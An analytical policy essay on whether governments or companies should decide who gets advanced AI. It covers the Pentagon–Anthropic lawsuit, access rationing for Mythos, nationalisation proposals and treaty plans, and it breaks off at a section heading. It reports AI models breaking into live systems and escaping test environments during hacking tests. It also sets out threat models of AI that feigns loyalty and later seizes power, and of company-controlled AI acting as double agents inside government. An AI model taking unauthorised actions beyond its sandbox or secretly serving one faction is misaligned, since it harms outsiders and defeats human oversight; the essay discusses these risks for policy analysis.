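Officials can reward friends and punish critics without staging a coup. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of whether they would, because a lawsuit made much of the record public. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her ruling of 27 August 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he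 would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. That would have stopped a firm that made boots for the army from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

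Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI company it likes. But in his announcement, Hegseth also told private companies which AI they could use in work unrelated to defence. Although he did this to hurt the supplier, he was also deciding who could use its AI.

The government's reasons looked weak in court. They came from a four-page memorandum dated after both announcements. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company had no way to reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the memorandum wrote in an email to the company about their contract talks, "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos. Lin ruled that the government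 had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond first.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. He and his colleague had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but thought this law depends on what a company does, not on its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Trump nominated both judges in the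 majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson.

The case is not over. In a petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the administration asked the full court on 18 November to leave the ruling alone. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

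The evidence of retaliation seems strong for the February announcements. It is much weaker for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems, because an army has an ordinary reason not to rely on a tool whose maker objects to some of its uses. The dispute also doesn't prove that the June export order was another punishment, since a warning from Amazon had prompted that order. But it does show that senior officials were willing to use national security powers very broadly against a company that had argued with them in public. A hospital director who criticised the government would have good reason to wonder whether this would affect her place on an access list.

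### Elections, courts and secrecy

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a version of this argument in support of the Pentagon. It holds that officials who answer to the American people should set the terms of war, and that a vendor should not have a veto over lawful operations.

The argument from accountability to voters is persuasive for military operations. Amodei himself had said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But accountability is a reason to let elected officials make the final decision, not to let them decide alone. Elections are also an imprecise check on an access list that officials can change at any time. A president in his final term will not face the voters again, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about.

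Secrecy makes this worse because it hides bad reasons as well as good ones. Anthropic did not see the documents behind its designation until after it sued. When the Justice Department had to defend the ban in court, it described a much narrower one than Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

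So the courts did provide a check, at least for a rich company with good lawyers. A small clinic would find going to court much harder. Lin's final ruling also came exactly six months after the February announcements, although she had blocked the measures earlier with an injunction. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the military. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

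### Mistakes and missed inventions

Even an honest government can do harm, because when one office makes every decision, nobody else can correct its mistakes. If the Commerce Department overreacted to Amazon's warning in June, as seems likely, no other body could restore users' access to Fable 5.

Whether a second decision-maker helps depends on the rule for combining the two decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two offices each wrongly refuse 10 percent of safe applicants and wrongly approve 10 percent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve an applicant, they wrongly approve only 1 percent of dangerous applicants but wrongly refuse 19 percent of safe ones. If approval from either office is enough, they wrongly refuse only 1 percent of safe applicants but wrongly approve 19 percent of dangerous ones.

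| Who must approve | Safe applicants refused | Dangerous applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two offices | 1% | 19% |
| Both offices | 19% | 1% |

Suppose two offices each make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, independently of each other. If either can approve an applicant, a safe applicant is refused only when both offices are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A dangerous applicant is approved unless both refuse, so it has a 19 percent chance of approval (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both offices to approve reverses these figures. Wrongful refusals may be the greater worry for a model that mainly helps hospitals repair software, but wrongful approvals are much worse for one that could help somebody design a virus. In that case, even a single cautious office might be better than two that can each approve alone. A second office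 also helps less if both rely on the same test results, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

Government control could reduce innovation, though this loss is harder to count because nobody can list the inventions that did not happen. Adam Thierer makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He was writing mainly against government ownership, after Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a 50 percent public stake in the big AI companies and officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting companies try many of them and customers choose. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms and technical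 approaches deserved support. He would prefer taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument also applies to a lasting system of selection, even one that falls far short of nationalisation, because officials who choose the users also choose which uses people try first. A large bank can show a committee that it is a serious applicant more easily than three engineers with an odd idea for testing pacemakers, even if the engineers' idea is better. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was too short to have prevented many inventions.

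Governments have also produced a great deal of technology themselves. The American military built GPS, which no company was likely to build at the time. But it also deliberately made the public signal less accurate until May 2000. When President Clinton ended the practice, satellite navigation became far more useful to drivers. GPS is evidence that states can innovate, but it also supports Thierer's argument about access.

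### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

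Power centralisation got an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. The average estimates of a catastrophe were also high.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's) | about 17% | 9% |
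| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8 percent.

The order of the risks means little because the 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation, 12.1 to 24.8 percent, includes every other figure in the middle column. Power centralisation is also a very broad category. It covers companies as well as governments, growing inequality, and an unfair division of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or lasting authoritarian rule. So an expert who expected a few companies to become far too rich could give the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

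The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated severity only for risks they knew about. Only about 20 percent of the invitations the researchers could track led to a completed survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts in a field often consider extreme outcomes more likely than people with good forecasting records do. The study is decent evidence that many specialists take power concentration seriously, but not that they think governments are the main source of it. The same experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

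### If the AI itself is the greater danger

Some people think that losing control of AI is a greater danger than a tyrant using it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", which holds that AI may escape human control and wipe out humanity. Its supporters also tend to expect AI progress to speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research. If they are right, it might look safer for one government to keep the technology under tight control than for a hundred organisations to have it with weaker controls.

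Hadshar and Davidson accept that the risk from misaligned AI could overturn their verdict against a single project. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and doubt that this risk outweighs the risk from concentrated power, though they have not modelled the comparison. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent could agree with them about nearly everything else and still want a single project.

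But the fear of losing control, like Barnett's argument about training, is mainly a reason for strict rules about building AI. Limiting who can use a model doesn't prevent it from escaping during training. Limits on access do help somewhat, since fewer people can remove a model's safeguards or connect it to a power grid, but a safety rule for everyone would bring much of the same benefit.

A government deciding alone may also take risks that the rest of the world would refuse. Katzke and Futerman give an example with invented probabilities. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival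 counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. A farmer in Kenya may find Chinese dominance far better than extinction, but she bears the same 10 percent risk and has no say in the decision.

They do not think states have to race. If each could verify that the other was holding back, both would do much better. In their illustrative scoring, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if they race.

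The two dangers can also occur together. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who seizes power using AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the systems could later take power for themselves. By then, the leader might already have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have helped stop them.

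## Why should governments decide, and not the companies?

If governments did not decide who gets advanced AI, companies would make most of the decisions, and their choices can hurt people who never agreed to them. Voters cannot remove a chief executive. A company can close the account of a customer it catches lying, but it cannot fine anyone or search a building. One company might also become too powerful for any government to restrain. These are strong reasons for governments to make the final decision on dangerous models, but much weaker reasons for them to decide alone.

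### How Anthropic rationed Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos, while discussing the model's abilities with US officials. It announced on 7 April that it would not put the preview version on general sale, because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

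Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations. It looked for those whose software so many others rely on that an attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were scarce in the first.

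This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it favours large suppliers over a hospital that wrote its own records system, even if nobody else is likely to look for flaws in that system. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need tools like these.

A private company was also making choices that resembled foreign policy. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

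Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the model. OpenAI similarly vetted security researchers and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Rationing also helps the companies commercially, because they can sell a dangerous model to selected customers before they know how to sell it safely to everyone.

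Since October, Anthropic has published much clearer rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Main use | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
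| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic's process is currently more open than the US government's. A regional hospital can read what Anthropic requires it to prove, apply for the first level of access, and apply again after seven days if it is turned down. It can do none of this with the government's list of trusted partners.

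A rejected hospital can only ask the same company to reconsider. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At the highest level, it reviews every application with the US government, so it no longer makes those decisions alone.

### Bans in the terms of service

Companies also exclude customers by country, through contracts rather than law. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and other unsupported regions to any organisation more than half owned by companies based in those regions, wherever it operates. A software firm in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company can't keep using Anthropic's services without breaching the terms.

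Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help their intelligence services, which are real risks. Anthropic also worried that these companies could copy its models' abilities through distillation and then compete with American and allied technology firms. That worry is partly about security and partly about business, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered. The same rule cuts off a Chinese-owned hotel in Lisbon and a supplier to the Chinese army, and neither the Portuguese government nor the US Congress voted on it.

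### Harm to people outside the contract

A developer and a customer can agree on a price, permitted uses, and who pays if the model fails. But if the customer uses the model to attack a bank and knocks it offline, the bank's account holders are harmed even though they had no part in that agreement. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it is one of the oldest reasons for governments to regulate.

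On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

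OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent had escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treats the episode as more a failure of containment than an attack. That seems right, and Anthropic's tests ran without the safeguards its customers normally face. Even so, the organisations the models entered had no part in designing the tests. Anthropic later brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and gave it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. This is better than Anthropic investigating itself, but Anthropic still chose the investigator and agreed the terms with it.

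These incidents support outside supervision, but they don't show that governments are more careful than companies. A test by the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, also went wrong.

The models' hacking ability increases the potential harm. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, and called the model a step up in a field where performance was already rising fast. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

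Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws in the real world, because organisations were also spending far more on the search. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks, but $100 million of free use would pay for a lot of searching with an older model too.

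This evidence justifies caution about who gets such a model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* goes further and calls Mythos a national security risk that needs urgent action from policymakers.

Courts can make a company pay for the damage it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $400 million from releasing a model, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that the release causes $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2.5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $250 million, so it still has a financial reason to release the model.

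| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50 billion (everything it has) | $250 million | $400 million |
| Everyone together | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $400 million, plus the benefit to users |

The release is a bad bet for society unless users gain more than $2.1 billion, but it is a good bet for the company because other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss. Compulsory insurance could close this gap between the company's interests and society's, but only if an insurer would cover a loss that large.

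Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, has said that the leading AI laboratories may need to be nationalised if their legal liabilities become too large for them. *唯有AI國有化 才能承擔最後責任？*, a Taiwanese opinion piece in 聯合新聞網 that discusses his remark, replies that liability law, regulation, safety standards and insurance can all deal with harm to others. It asks when these would stop being enough, which is a better question than whether AI is dangerous.

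The argument from external harm therefore supports a public body that can stop a release or attach conditions to it. It doesn't show that this body should decide alone, partly because refusing access can also hurt outsiders. If officials deny a hospital a model that would have found a flaw in its records system, and criminals use that flaw to steal records, the patients are harmed by a decision they had no part in. A government also has little reason to count harm to foreigners.

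### Who has a mandate?

Supporters of the Pentagon argued that elected officials should outrank a vendor in military matters, and some people extend that argument to AI in general. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders objects that a handful of billionaires may determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input".

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it "is not elected" and argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, within the law. It adds that giving any government powerful AI risks concentrating power.

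Yet the same document leaves many decisions to OpenAI. The company will give priority to partners who share its values, mainly the United States and its allies, and will judge each on its respect for human rights and the quality of its oversight. It may suspend or end a partnership if a government behaves badly enough. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, or decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment. Many people would agree with these limits, but if an elected government in Asia wants AI for its police, a company in San Francisco will judge whether that country's democracy is good enough.

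If governments alone made these judgments, a company could not protect citizens by refusing to help their own government with mass surveillance. The mandate argument therefore supports letting elected officials block a company's sales to customers it has chosen more strongly than it supports making the company serve every customer officials choose.

A mandate also comes from a particular group of people. An American president has one from American voters, within the powers that Congress has granted, but not from people in Portugal.

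Public distrust of AI companies doesn't amount to trust in officials. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that feeling towards large technology companies has hardened in much of the West, over worries such as jobs, surveillance and the influence of unelected executives. Someone who worries about surveillance may well fear the government more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". An order from a minister would not meet both conditions. The signers also chose to take part, so their number is weak evidence of what share of the public agrees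 with them.

### The power to enforce

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is hard to enforce. The Free Press Journal reports that some Chinese firms get around it through "transfer stations", services that pass requests through Claude accounts abroad. Anthropic looks for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer and shuts down the accounts it catches. The evasion breaks Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly no American or Chinese law, so a firm that loses its account can look for another.

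A government could apply one rule to every developer under its jurisdiction. When only one company turns a customer away, the customer can go to a competitor, so the careful company loses money and the public may be no safer. Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms. But RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, notes that some users in China reach both Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A government could make such evasion a crime, demand payment records and ask foreign police for help.

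A strong argument for law is that companies can keep a voluntary promise to refuse dangerous customers much more easily when their competitors have to make it too.

However, officials depend on the company to carry out the law. Anthropic's staff can see the suspicious requests and close the account, while the Commerce Department has to ask them to. The power to enforce a decision is also different from the right to make it. Police officers enforce court judgments without deciding the cases. Officials could enforce an access list in the same way, even if a panel that included researchers and hospitals wrote it.

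### Could a company outgrow the state?

Everything so far assumes that a government could control an AI company if it tried. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains how that could stop being true. Cotra begins with the analogy that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can find them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies to defend against other armies' AI.

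This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell models of similar quality. ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and the leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A government that distrusts one supplier can use another's model to check it.

A short lead between AI companies would matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would lead by thirty months of progress at the old pace. That is about the gap between the models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026.

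At some point, Cotra argues, neither ordinary institutions nor any other company's AI could defend people against the leading company's AI, so they would have to rely on that same AI (Claude, for example) to protect them from it. The company could then sell its AI to the government. If it had secretly trained that AI to obey its chief executive, copies of it throughout the government would act something like double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

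The weakest step is the speed-up, and Cotra acknowledges that her conclusion depends heavily on how fast AI improves. So far, leads have been short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April with an unusual lead in hacking, and by late June OpenAI and the administration thought GPT-5.6 was about as good. This is reassuring for now, but less so for a period in which AI does most of the research, because Cotra thinks a lead of under three months could then become overwhelming.

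A company could also gain too much influence over the state well before it could defeat an army. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, and perhaps to use their own models to persuade the public. In one case he mentions, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

Cotra considers ensuring that several companies always have equally advanced AI, but that would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in two other rules. If a company uses a model internally, it would have to sell that model to anyone. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules.

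The first rule conflicts with Project Glasswing. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it, then gave it only to selected organisations. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to either sell the model to everyone, including people who wanted to attack hospitals, or stop using it. A short delay for repairs might be a reasonable exception, but every month of delay gives the company some of the exclusive access the rule is meant to prevent.

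Cotra's argument counts against narrow access lists, including a government's, even though it seems to favour state control. It does require a state strong enough to inspect the leading company and force it to comply. But if officials took sole control of the best AI to stop a company from having it, everyone else would depend on them, and a small group in government could use the AI in a coup.

### Should the public own the companies?

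Some people think rules will never be enough and the state should own the AI companies. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he treats the issue as one of sovereignty and writes that "the people must win". He wants the state to take the companies without paying their owners.

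Ackerman set out his legal plan a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct parts of the civilian economy for national security, for example by giving the Pentagon first claim on a scarce product. AI companies constantly say their technology is vital to national security, and Ackerman would apply the act to them on that basis. Under his plan, if the AI boom collapsed and the companies asked for a rescue, the government could set prices just above confiscation and put the companies into receivership.

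Ackerman admits that the Defense Production Act may not permit outright nationalisation. In the Youngstown case of 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the following year Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes that creative lawyers, and new judges if necessary, can overcome these obstacles.

His plan would put enormous trust in whoever is president. The Pentagon has already threatened Anthropic with the same act. A socialist government that weakened the courts to take over AI companies would leave both the companies and the weaker courts to its successor.

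Senator Sanders defends his proposed 50 percent public stake by arguing that AI depends on knowledge from people's books and other work. A legal commentary in Reason (2026) argues that taking the shares would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. A recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so paying for half of that company alone would cost about $480 billion.

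In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that the US wait to nationalize the two companies until they are cheaper. They note that both companies' founders said they could be trusted to develop AI in humanity's interest, and argue that the market then changed the companies as it had changed Google and Meta. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*).

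On *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast from the Singaporean bank DBS, the bank's chief economist, Taimur Baig, and the economist Anthony Annett make a case for nationalising parts of the AI industry on grounds of public safety, strategic importance and fairness. They compare AI with nuclear technology, which can power or destroy a city and which states control tightly. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. Since public money paid for much of the early research, they think the public deserves a share of the profits, which the state could distribute as a dividend.

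Khanna counters in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* that inspectors can fence off a reactor and account for uranium, but model files and know-how have already spread across borders. Government ownership would probably also slow AI development. Khanna divides the industry into frontier models, the chips and data centres that run them, and the thousands of small companies that build applications. The case for nationalisation is strongest for frontier models and very weak for companies that build applications, such as a delivery company with a chatbot.

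Khanna would prefer the state to act as a referee. The state would require tests and certification before companies could use high-risk systems, along with independent audits and reports of serious incidents. It could also run "sandboxes", in which companies try new products under close supervision, as Singapore's financial regulator already does for banking technology.

The objection about uranium holds for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released, but not for the best closed models, whose weights sit on a few companies' servers where inspectors could find them. Khanna seems to accept this, because the article ends by saying that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. A referee who holds the keys has close to sole control over the models in dispute. How close depends on whether holding the keys means setting a safety test or choosing the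 customers.

There are also many options between full public ownership and none. Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun gradually, through subsidies, export controls and public shareholdings. The US government owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Kalash favours small, non-voting government shareholdings, whose returns could pay for public computing power, retraining or access for schools.

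A stake like that would give citizens some of the gains from AI while still letting the company decide who can use it. Full ownership would give officials both the profits and control over access, unless the law gave that control to someone else. It would also make them weaker regulators, since a government that owns an AI company loses money when it delays that company's model. Kalash warns about this conflict when the state is shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and suggests keeping the shares in a separate fund behind strong legal barriers.

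Some people who don't oppose regulation also fear political misuse. A week before the June order, which he later defended, David Sacks warned that direct government ownership could lead to AI that conditions people's benefits "on approved behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

### Restraint needs strong states

If AI might cause human extinction, someone may have to stop companies and other states from building it, and only governments have any chance of doing that. Barnett describes how governments could lose this ability. Chips could spread to too many hidden places. Researchers could learn to train large models across many small sites. Someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model that nobody can recall. So many people could come to depend on AI that restricting it becomes politically impossible.

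Better algorithms are a particular problem because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments banned training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, a dangerous model that now needs 100 times that amount would fit under the limit in about four years at the slowest rate, and in less than fourteen months at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms.

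Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting computing power in large data centres. This would let many people keep using AI, but a university that rents its chips can lose access to them much more easily than one that owns them.

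Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, have drafted a treaty along these lines. They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the two papers don't independently support each other. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

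Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. So the treaty has to cover everyone, and its members have to be able to find secret data centres, question researchers and impose sanctions. As a last resort, they might disrupt another country's project. No company can lawfully do these things to a competitor or a foreign state.

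The plan's proponents concede that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. Accepting that risk looks reasonable to someone who takes a 10 percent chance of extinction seriously, but reckless to someone who thinks the chance is near zero. The plan would give states power over building AI, and people could keep using existing models.

The treaty would still affect who gets access to AI. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs it, and could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and putting economic pressure on those that don't. A small country would then depend on the council for its AI without having a seat on it.

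## What happens to countries that have no say?

Most countries already depend on two foreign governments for the best AI and have no say in what either decides. The international claim, that no single state or small group should decide for the world, would be mostly a matter of principle if losing access did these countries little harm. The June 2026 order seems to have done little economic damage in the 19 days before Fable 5 became available again. But it persuaded many governments that they could not rely on the United States, and their options for reducing that reliance are expensive, slow or risky.

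### What the June order did abroad

Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced model. He said British researchers had been studying it, companies testing it and hospitals trying it out, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, which cites Euronews. These were trials, which fits with Fable 5 having been on sale for only three days. In *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), the Dutch technology news site IO+ expected little immediate economic harm, because probably no European company had yet built its business around the two models.

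A few firms were already using the models in their daily operations, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that their work stopped mid-task. Customers who bought access through a large cloud company were not protected, and lost it at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers.

Losing Mythos was probably more serious than losing Fable. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos to look for flaws in their software, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). In response, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI instead. Within ten days, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model too.

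Politicians who agree on very little concluded that their countries need more control over AI. In France, Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes Jordan Bardella of the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the radical left calling for national sovereignty over AI. Bardella wanted more support for Mistral, the leading French AI company. Mélenchon's party also wanted negotiations at the United Nations. According to Antena 3, the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable back, called AI increasingly a matter of national sovereignty, and urged his country to develop its own models faster.

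European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. G7 leaders met in France the following week, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the guests. Allies raised the question of access, but the United States conceded nothing on the ban, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Models Trying to Replace Fable* (2026).

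On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had already published a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) notes that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and that only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

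More data centres would not have kept Fable running either. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, points out that Washington can have an American service switched off even if it is hosted on French soil. The paper gives two earlier examples of this power. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

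### The same skill for attack and defence

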